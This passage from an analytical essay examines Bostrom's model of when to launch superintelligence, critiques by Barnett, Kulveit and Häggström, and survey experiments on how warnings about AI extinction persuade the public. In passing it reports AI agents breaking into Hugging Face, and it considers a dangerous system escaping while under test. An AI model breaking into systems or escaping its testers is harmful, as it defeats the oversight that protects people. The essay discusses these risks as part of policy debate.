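A heart patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a constant rate *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 a year before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*<sub>0</sub>, and safety research removes a fixed fraction *g* of what remains each year. If we write *r* for −ln(1 − *g*), a launch after *t* years has a risk of *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>, and the average person can expect to live for:

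E(*t*) = (1 − e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>) / *m*<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup> × (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>) / *m*<sub>1</sub>

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best time to launch is:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

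If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting does not pay and the model recommends launching at once.

With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls at the same rate, it is 9.4 years. The longest waits come from a high risk that falls slowly but steadily. If the 50 per cent risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once, because deaths during a delay would outweigh the gain in safety. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, 1.7 years is enough to make the launch fairly safe.

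Bostrom then adds three complications. Many people care less about years in the distant future, so he discounts later years at 3 per cent a year. Next he assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good. Finally, he makes each extra year worth less than the one before, because few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The table shows how the best delay changes as he adds each complication.

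| Starting risk, and how fast it falls | Basic model | With discounting | And life twice as good | And extra years worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% a year | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting matters because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, they are worth about as much as 33 years lived now, while the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching therefore falls from 97 to about 44 per cent. But a better life after the launch favours launching earlier, because people who discount the future want that life to begin soon.

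Bostrom says these changes do not overturn his basic result that most of the best delays are modest. That is true when safety research progresses quickly. In the middle row of the table, where it progresses slowly, the best delay goes from zero to 29 years and back to zero as the assumptions about people's preferences change, and no safety research could settle those assumptions.

### What a year's pause has to achieve

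We can check the cost of a delay with actual death rates. At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the 8.2 billion people alive. Suppose a superintelligence is ready now. There is a 20 per cent chance that launching it would kill everyone, and otherwise it would stop nearly all deaths. If its makers launch it today, the average person has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. If they wait a year, that person first has to survive the year and then the launch. The two options are equally good if the new risk, *p*, satisfies:

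0.9925 × (1 − *p*) = 0.80

*p* ≈ 19.4%

A year's pause is therefore worth it if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points, which is 3 per cent of the original risk. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, a reduction of 0.4 points is enough. If it starts at 1 per cent, the pause has to remove about three-quarters of it. The required reduction shrinks as the starting risk rises because a death during the pause counts as a loss only if the launch would have saved that person.

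This makes pausing look considerably better than Bostrom's timing model does. When a 20 per cent risk falls by a tenth each year, the first year removes two percentage points, more than three times what is needed, yet the best delay in his model is only eight months. The main reason is that his model uses a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. He chose that rate to give people an average of 40 years left, but most people die old, so far fewer of those alive today will die in the next few years than the model assumes. If we put 0.75 per cent into his formula instead, the best delay is about 11 years. The real best delay would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people alive now will rise as they age. For a starting risk of 5 per cent, launching at once is still best under the formula.

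In the version he posted on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. That is reasonable for a simple model, but the advice applies equally to the short delays he derives from it.

The 0.6 points also depend on some generous assumptions about AI. One is that a successful launch saves everyone who would otherwise die that year, although new treatments need trials and factories. If the cures came some time after the launch, a pause would still lead to deaths by delaying them. It would lead to fewer deaths if people could use the pause to build the factories and prepare the trials.

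The calculation also treats deaths during the pause and deaths in the catastrophe as equally bad, which is roughly right if both victims lose more than a thousand years. If AI would add only 20 years to each life, somebody who dies during the pause loses those 20 years, while somebody killed by AI loses 60 on average. Deaths during the pause then reduce expected life by about 0.12 years per person (0.8 × 0.0075 × 20). But the pause also gives everyone another year before they face a 20 per cent risk of being killed by AI, which adds 0.2 expected years per person. So a year's pause is worthwhile even if it makes the AI no safer.

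Finally, somebody has to judge whether the pause would reduce the risk by the required 0.6 percentage points. Estimates of the risk differ by tens of points, so nobody could confirm such a small reduction by comparing forecasts from before and after the pause. People would have to judge by what researchers could do with the extra year.

### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have a system capable of AGI, because they can test it directly and use it to help with the work. In one version of the model, research reduces the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three or four months after such a system exists. The annual rate then falls to 25 per cent for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent for the following five years, and 2 per cent after that.

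Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk, now 20 per cent, falls by 5 per cent a year until then. In the model, the best plan is to pause for about nine months once the system is ready. If the risk is now 50 per cent, the best pause is about 16 months. If people can also speed up AI development, the best plan in both cases is to skip the five years altogether and then pause for 16 months. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

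The advice follows from his guesses about when safety research will be most productive. These are plausible, since it is easier to study something that exists. But in his model a catastrophe can happen only at launch, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on an AI model that OpenAI had not released. If a dangerous system could escape while researchers are testing it, the months after it is first built would be the most dangerous as well as the most productive, and there would be less reason to hurry towards them.

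In another version, developers can run safety tests that give imperfect evidence about the risk. When AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from about 15 to 11.5 per cent. In some other cases testing leads to an earlier launch, because good results make it reasonable to stop waiting. Bostrom points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

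Bostrom also accepts that medical progress could justify a much longer wait. If we became confident that doctors would reduce the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, without AGI, then waiting 50 years for AGI would be no worse than waiting less than ten years is now. A commenter on LessWrong complained that the paper never estimates how likely this is, though it models the progress of safety research in great detail. Others recommended cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress on either ageing or cryonics would be a good reason to delay AI. But he thought that research on ageing had been slow so far, and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics even though there is some chance that it already works.

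A real pause would also be messier than the one in Bostrom's model, and he lists many ways it could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit later calls for caution, push the work into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. Computer hardware might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. He finds it safer for the leading developer to give up its lead voluntarily and spend the time on safety, because such a pause ends on its own when a competitor catches up. However, he puts the current lead at only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses his model recommends.

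### Barnett's case for acceleration

Concern for living people can thus lead someone to want AI sooner, and MacAskill warned in 2022 that this framing would create accelerationists. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues for this position more directly than Bostrom does. He expects faster medical progress and much greater prosperity for billions of people now alive, and thinks nobody can reliably predict a policy's effects over millions or billions of years.

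Barnett begins with Bostrom's older argument, which rests on the vast number of future lives. He says this makes sense for an asteroid, which would leave nobody to settle space. But AI systems that killed us might build a civilisation of their own, which he calls a catastrophe of replacement. It would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people who died, but he thinks we should compare it with the billions of people AI could save.

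Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. Both judgments fit the arithmetic above, in which a one-year delay must lower a small risk by about 0.75 points to be worthwhile, and a ten-year delay by about seven. He says nearly a billion people would die during a ten-year delay. At the present death rate, the number would be about 620 million, though deaths will rise as the world's population ages.

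He favours acceleration because he thinks the chance that AI directly causes extinction is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He points out that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and improved the next version. His argument resembles Carlsmith's hope that the world will learn from early failures, and it depends on those failures being small enough to survive. As one commenter said, learning from experience takes time, so it is an odd reason to want AI to advance faster than it already does.

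In January 2026, six months before the attack on Hugging Face, Barnett also wrote that he saw no empirical basis for thinking that the good behaviour of current models was an elaborate deception. The attack is a reason not to be complacent about what AI systems will do, but it is weak evidence for the kind of long-term deception Barnett doubted, because the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

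Another commenter suggested speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, while slowing down the general systems that people fear. Barnett replied that medical progress depends on the wider economy. He argued that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because these also required other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. He thinks only general AI agents that can do many kinds of work would speed up all the industries involved, and that what makes these agents useful also makes them dangerous. If he is right, we can't get most of the benefit without the risk. But superintelligence would also be less likely to end ageing soon after its launch, and people who are already old would gain the least.

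### Caring about more than one's own lifespan

In a LessWrong comment on the paper, Jan Kulveit objected that it leaves out much of what living people want. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. People alive today have these wishes, including wishes about what happens after they die, so his objection doesn't require giving any weight to the interests of people who don't yet exist.

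Bostrom replied that he thought the person-affecting stance might be one part of a more plausible view, and that it was worth finding out what it implies. He was not defending it as correct or as his all-things-considered view. The paper argues that people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while the grandchildren may want an earlier one to save their grandparents. He said the wish for humanity to survive belonged in a separate analysis, which he had put off and might never write.

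The reply about families is reasonable if the only question is how long each relative lives. The wish for humanity to survive is harder to set aside. It doesn't cancel out in the same way, because nobody in the model has an equally strong wish for humanity to end.

One reader tested how much this matters by rebuilding the basic model and assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date moves from eight months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, still 25 times what it is now, and the risk at launch falls to about 6 per cent. Immediate launch was not the best choice in any case in the rebuilt model. The reader also found an error in one of the paper's tables, where a delay of 14.3 years should be 31.4. A fairly modest concern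 for the future is therefore enough to reverse much of the paper's advice, at least if people are as willing to give up years they don't yet have as the reader assumed.

### Who gets the extra years

The best time to launch also differs from person to person. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5 per cent chance of dying in the next year. If the risk from AI is 20 per cent, a year's pause has to lower that risk by about four percentage points to be in that person's interest. For a healthy 20-year-old, a reduction of 0.06 points is enough.

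Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. He adds that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the best delay further. One objection is that a person who has reached 70 has already had a full life, so the interests of the young should count for more. Bostrom thinks this idea seems attractive mostly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Many old people also do not share it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

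All of this assumes that everyone gets the new treatments. A commenter on LessWrong imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires live for 1,400 years, which would raise average life expectancy by about four hours. If 1 per cent of people got the treatments and everyone else kept their 40 years, the average would be 53.6 years, and the limit on acceptable risk would fall from 97 to 25 per cent. Even within that limit, the other 99 per cent would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and individuals might benefit more than others but leaves that question outside the paper's scope, which is a serious gap in an argument that appeals to the interests of everyone alive.

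Other commenters feared that AI that obeys a few powerful people could force everyone else into permanent servitude. A model that treats immediate death as the worst outcome cannot account for this.

A commenter criticised a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could stand for the expected share of people who die. In the simple model, then, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. The commenter argued that most people would find the second option monstrous, even though it leaves some people alive to continue the human race. Bostrom replied that he had meant to show only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97 per cent, not that a 97 per cent risk was acceptable. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even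 if the expected consequences are the same. Both replies are fair, but in the first he concedes that a longer average life is not enough to justify a launch.

### Consent and the use of the paper as advice

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, was alarmed by Bostrom's paper, although he regards Bostrom as one of the greatest influences on his thinking about AI. At 58 he is well above the median age, so on Bostrom's reasoning he should want superintelligence sooner than most people do. Instead he worries about surviving until he is 65. He suspects that if you asked ordinary people what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, most would reject even 1 per cent as absurd. Both his suspicion and the assumption that people would accept a much higher risk are guesses.

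Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, whereas a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone on Earth. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree to the launch, but he does not demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

Kulveit made a related point on LessWrong, and Bostrom replied that one can analyse the consequences of a choice without saying who ought to make it. He also doubted that the actual decision would come from an ideal or fully legitimate process. His reply is a good defence of doing the analysis, but it does not meet the demand for consent. A majority vote would not fully meet it either, because a vote to wait would also impose deaths on people who would rather have taken the risk.

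Kulveit also predicted that people would loosely quote the paper as support for going faster and forget its many restrictions. Bostrom called that plausible and said he had no special talent for staying "on message". The paper states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström regards such disclaimers as a way of denying responsibility, and says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares. He particularly worries that it will encourage Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to press ahead.

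The paper's wording partly supports its critics. One version says it becomes "clear" that people will live longer on average if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while the LessWrong version calls this only "plausible". The weaker word is justified because the models' results depend on an untested cure for ageing, who receives it, and how quickly safety research reduces the risk.

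## Survey experiments on which message persuades

In 2022, Alexander advised people to talk about the listener's own death, but he was guessing how listeners would react. MacAskill replied in a comment on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* that Rethink Priorities had tested messages on the educated general public, who responded about equally well to longtermism and existential risk.

MacAskill listed the three most successful messages. One used the pandemic as a reason to prepare for other risks to humanity's long-term future. Another was that any one threat is unlikely in any one year, but the chance that "your children or grandchildren" will face one of them is uncomfortably high. The third was about ensuring a good future for our children's children and their children. The terms "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did a fair amount better than "existential risk", which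 Alexander preferred.

Rethink had not tested a message about AI, but it had asked how much governments should prepare for about ten dangers. AI came last, though MacAskill did not think this result was very informative. Few people had used a capable chatbot at the time, since OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022.

Another commenter asked for a link to the results, having failed to find them on Rethink's website. This commenter thought the first two messages were much more about risk than about longtermism, and suspected that the third succeeded partly because "ensure a good future" also hints at risk. The commenter seems right about the first two, but those messages don't support Alexander's pitch either, because neither tells readers that they themselves might die. The message about children and grandchildren comes closest, but it is more like Yudkowsky's later appeal to parents.

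### Labels and short descriptions

Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies in November 2024 as *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*. Donors on the funding site Manifund paid for them, and Open Philanthropy provided additional funding. Respondents rated each item on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal".

In the British study, about 1,200 adults rated the names and descriptions of several causes and ideas. Some of the results were:

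| Item | Average rating | Share of people expected to rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Longtermism came last by a wide margin, although its average rating of 4.75 was above the midpoint of the scale, meaning people mildly liked it. It was also the topic they least wanted to learn more about. AI safety tied for first, doing much better than AI had in the question about government preparation.

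The second study tested whether people disliked the word "longtermism" or the idea itself. Rethink randomly divided about 2,100 American adults into three groups, who saw only the names of various ideas, only the descriptions, or both. Longtermism did badly in all three. Descriptions made most of the other ideas more popular, but not longtermism. Its description said the long-term future was "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", whereas the descriptions of risk reduction listed specific threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents may therefore have preferred addressing concrete dangers to an abstract philosophy, regardless of who the victims would be. Rethink acknowledged this possibility, and added that some longtermist arguments might still be popular even if the label is not.

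The third study is the most relevant to talk of extinction. About 1,400 American adults rated movements for different causes, and each was randomly assigned a mild or a more controversial description of each cause. The mild description of work on AI risk was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation. The controversial one was about preventing threats from AI that "could threaten the extinction of humanity". Across causes, people generally liked the controversial descriptions less. The gap was large for factory farming and for the welfare of digital minds, but there was no gap for pandemics, even though the controversial description mentioned the possible destruction of humanity.

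So mentioning the end of humanity does not always put people off. Rethink suggested that a warning about a catastrophic pandemic may no longer sound alarmist after COVID-19. If that is the reason, warnings about AI may become easier to accept after incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Also, only the mild description of AI work named a remedy, so a lower rating for the controversial one would not show that the word "extinction" caused it.

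Rethink warned against relying heavily on these pilots. Liking a movement is different from fearing what it warns about, and most respondents rated several items, which encouraged them to compare them. Still, the results support the half of Alexander's advice that said to stop introducing AI risk through longtermism. People's preferences were also hard to guess. Users bet on the results in six prediction markets that Rethink set up, and four of the markets favoured the wrong answer.

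### Campaigners' tests

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues compared 18 messages warning about AI, three on each of six themes. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and want public pressure to lead to stronger AI regulation. The paper lists no funder.

Researchers surveyed 1,063 American adults in October 2025 to learn which messages about AI would move people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs scored highest overall. Those about children also did well, and more consistently than any other theme. Existential risk scored lowest, and was last or second-last in most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth out of six.

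This kind of test forces people to choose, so one theme has to come last even if every message works. It doesn't show that a warning about extinction is worse than no warning. But Trippenbach and colleagues had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to lose, since they accept that the danger is real and say that early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them and others to act.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer two explanations for the low scores: people become defensive when reminded of their own death, and people ignore dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The first implies that "AI might kill you and everyone you know" should be an especially bad message, but the second implies that it should do better than a general warning about humanity, because it is about the listener. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred both explanations from research on other subjects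 and have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

A British trial had a similar result, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology entrepreneur who wants campaigners to begin with more immediate harms. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab ran a preregistered trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about harms from AI. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These look like relative scores, not percentages of people who would act.

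More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of support than a promise to sign one. But that figure covers everyone in the trial, so it can't show whether reading about extinction made people less likely to sign than reading about the environment did.

The entrepreneur also points out that about 300 people came to the largest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on the risk of extinction, while a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial, because signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a protest, and local people could hope to succeed.

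Warnings of catastrophe may work better later in a conversation. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel as they listen. The account that worked with all of them began with current problems, such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and then to future catastrophes. Focus groups are small, and Engagious was looking for a case for safety rules that would appeal to both sides, but this order is the reverse of what Nanda and Alexander recommended, at least for the general public.

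### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to directly compare the message "AI may kill you" with "AI may end humanity's future". Rethink compared longtermism with AI safety, and the campaigners compared extinction with jobs, children or the environment. The messages in each comparison differed in several ways, including the topic, how soon the harm would come and how believable it was.

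In a direct test, everyone would read the same account of how misaligned AI might cause a disaster, with the same date and probability. One group would then read that the disaster would kill them and the people they know, and another that it would prevent all future generations from existing. Researchers could offer both groups a real petition to sign. If about a quarter of people signed, as in the British trial, 1,500 people in each group would give a good chance of detecting a difference of about 4.5 percentage points. The organisations that have already run such surveys could run a test of this size.

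Experiments on other subjects suggest that a message can feel personal without changing what people do. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives in which a distant risk had come true. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding, and another, with 894, was about satellite cybersecurity. The risk felt closer to people who wrote these stories than to those who read an expert's account of the same subject, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. These effects are modest, and people who feel closer to a risk don't necessarily support a policy or give money.

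*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) measured policy support and willingness to donate. In the study, 1,654 parents read either a factual report on climate change or an AI-written letter from someone living in the future, who in some letters was their own child. The letters increased neither support for climate policy nor willingness to give a cash bonus to a reforestation charity. This casts doubt on Yudkowsky's assumption that thinking about their own children will make people support drastic measures. But the result may not apply to AI risk, because parents already know a lot about climate change and a letter from a future child implies that the child has survived.

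Some short messages change people's views on policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans for *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* and found that messages about AI's environmental benefits lowered support for regulation.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics object to warnings about extinction even if the warnings persuade people. They say a speculative danger distracts from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography, and that this distraction suits the companies responsible. A 2023 editorial in Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, called on people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and described "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive.

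*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that tested for such a distraction in 10,800 people. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks from AI, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

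The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The increases were small, but people had read only five headlines.

Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction. In the first experiment, headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. After a correction for the number of tests, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be due to chance.

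*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomed the result but objected to Hoes's use of the phrase "sci-fi doom" in announcing it. If anything, the phrase makes the finding more credible, because it suggests that she was not trying to defend talk of extinction.

However, the experiments test only part of the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi show that ordinary readers can worry about extinction without worrying less about bias. But a survey respondent can give both dangers the highest rating, while newspapers have limited space and governments have limited staff. The results therefore cannot rule out that ministers who spend a summit discussing extinction have less time for anything else.

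People in every group also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones over the next ten years, so their doubts extended to the near future. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a similar result among Americans asked about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. In an earlier survey, 59 per cent had agreed with the statement. Among those who disagreed, many thought other threats were more urgent, and 23.4 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Many of these objections were about whether AI is likely to kill people soon, which is the question Alexander wanted people to argue about.

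### From belief to action

A longer discussion may change people's minds more than five headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on an evening event at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. Among 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

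Newcomers changed their minds most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. But the study had no control group, about half of the audience did not complete both surveys, and Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may also feel some pressure to agree with him.

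The results also depend on how researchers ask about a change of mind. In the pilot experiment described in *Effective AI Outreach*, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79 per cent then said they were more concerned. A survey of about 570 people by AI Impacts instead compared their estimates of the risk. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, arguments for the risk raised the estimates by only 1.3 per cent on average. When people also saw counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimates than raised them.

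Even people who believe the warning may not treat it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, left AI out of their top two. The title overstates this result, since people can care about more than two issues. But if many people already believe the warning without making it a priority, repeating it may not achieve much. Respondents were not asked when they expected extinction, and some may have assumed it would come long after their own deaths.

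These studies measure how a message affects the average member of the public, whereas Nanda and Zabel wanted to recruit a small number of people to work on the problem. Suppose one message mildly pleases everyone, and another annoys 99 people out of 100 but leads the last one to change careers. The first would score higher in nearly any survey, but a recruiter would prefer the second. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that people who already work on AI safety are unusually able to hear about their own deaths and still act. Politicians may also respond differently from voters. The entrepreneur who reported the British trial notes that ControlAI, a campaign group, used the extinction argument to win public support for AI safety measures from more than a hundred British parliamentarians.

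Fear can also lead people to give up. Someone who left the Harvard event convinced that everyone was going to die would count in the survey as more concerned, even if they then decided nothing could be done. The entrepreneur thinks people act on harms that are specific, local, immediate and "fightable", and a data centre is much easier to fight than a superintelligence. Researchers could test how much this matters by suggesting a useful action in half of the extinction warnings and comparing how many people in each group have acted a month later.

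## Objections from people who give weight to the far future

MacAskill objected to Alexander's advice in 2022, but in his comment under *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, he wrote that a sane world would do far more to prevent global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. He worried about what people would do later if survival was the only reason anyone had given them.

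### Goals and means

MacAskill wanted people to promote what they fundamentally care about, or a weaker version of it. He cares about a good long-run future, and preventing extinction is one means to that. People who learn only the means may keep pursuing it after it stops working, or apply it in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, people who hear that eating less meat is good for their health may replace beef with chicken, which is worse for animals because many more chickens die for the same amount of meat. MacAskill also thought the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s had left environmentalists hating one of the best sources of clean energy.

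He therefore preferred ideas that would still guide people well if a war broke out or AI forecasts changed, and that the speaker expected to still believe in ten years. He thought the moderate form of longtermism met this standard. He accepted that others might be more confident about the importance of AI, and suggested promoting both ideas to see which caught on.

MacAskill also doubted Alexander's claim that longtermists and other thoughtful people rarely disagree in practice. He thought that even if the claim was true in 2022, it could easily stop being true as more money went into the field or new evidence came in.

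Nanda replied that anyone who works on AI risk has to accept the arguments about AI anyway, so starting with longtermism only adds a step. He thought very few people accept those arguments but choose another cause because they give no weight to future generations. He also questioned the value of spreading concern for the long term if AI would transform the world within 20 years, unless the new values somehow ended up in the AI. He limited his argument to recruiting people for careers in AI safety and did not apply it to changing society's values.

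Nanda's reply looks stronger the shorter the timelines are. Someone who starts a five-year project on AI safety may never need to reconsider their goals, but a movement meant to last fifty years almost certainly will.

### MacAskill's warnings and what has happened since

MacAskill described three ways the framing could go wrong, one of which was that people would neglect futures in which AI systems do what their makers want, but the makers use them to lock in poor values. He thought a large share of the future's expected value would be lost this way.

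MacAskill still saw this neglect three years later. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), he urged the movement to expand well beyond traditional AI safety and work on problems such as the character and welfare of AI systems. According to a summary of a later interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he called AI character one of the most important and most neglected influences on the future. But the framing is probably not the main cause of the neglect, because people motivated by longtermism also neglect the quality of the future, as MacAskill says in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025). Some of them have begun to pay attention to it. In April 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a week of discussion on the subject and republished MacAskill's *Supplement* to his essays for the event.

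Some of this neglected work would also protect people alive today. If a small group used AI to seize power in 2035, its first victims would be people alive now, so they have good reason to want to prevent it. But they might not think of this risk if they had heard only that AI could kill them.

MacAskill also warned that people who care only about the present generation might learn how much AI could benefit them, judge the risk of misalignment to be small by comparison, and want AI sooner. Barnett now argues much as MacAskill predicted, and Bostrom calculates in a 2026 paper how large a risk such people should accept.

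There is no evidence that the framing converted Barnett, and he also rejects the longtermist case for delay. He says that a longtermist who wants to slow AI down has to show that the delay would permanently improve the course of civilisation. If AI systems will end up in control anyway, a delay might only postpone that. Somebody who cared a great deal about future generations but doubted that anyone could predict such lasting effects could still want faster progress. MacAskill himself said that accelerationism was already common in Silicon Valley in 2022, so it could spread without the framing.

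A discussion on LessWrong brings out how much of the warning holds for people who think the risk is high. One participant put the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at well above 50 per cent. He said that if he did not care about the future, he would probably still want to slow AI down, but less forcefully. He also pointed out where a policy of accepting a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year of faster progress would lead if people followed it for a century:

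1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%

Another participant answered that people who want to live for a thousand years would not keep taking such risks once they had what they wanted. By his estimates of the danger, concern for living people alone justified delaying wildly superhuman AI by about ten years. He gave only about a 7 per cent chance that the world would be nearly that cautious. If he is right, people who think the risk is high can work together for a long time before it matters whether they give weight to future generations. The gamble appeals mainly to people who think the risk is low or that delay would not reduce it.

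MacAskill's remaining worry was that if AI progress slowed down, people who had joined out of fear would move on to other things, and those who had raised the alarm would get a bad reputation.

Something like this briefly happened in 2025, when the people who had raised the alarm were losing credibility in Washington even though AI was still improving. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was saying the term was not useful, according to Fortune (2025). David Sacks, who led AI policy in the Trump administration, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes both men.

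By late 2026 AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and some forecasters had moved their dates earlier again. The slowdown MacAskill imagined has not happened, so nobody knows whether the people recruited by this argument would leave if it did. A better test may come around 2030, when the decade in Coxon's warning ends. If nothing had happened by then, longtermists would also be embarrassed, because many of them have given similar dates, but they would still have a reason to continue.

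### Is it honest to leave the future out?

Lifland's rough comparison of causes suggests that giving AI strong priority probably requires caring about future people. If so, a recruiter who recommends that priority but mentions only the listener's survival leaves out a premise the advice depends on.

He thought honesty mattered most with people who might work on the problem directly, because they should do so for coherent reasons. He was less sure about donors and less sure still about policymakers. He also agreed that society should do more about existential risk even for the sake of people alive today. But he thought the premise about the future became important when someone strongly recommended a career working on the problem to a particular person who could do something else.

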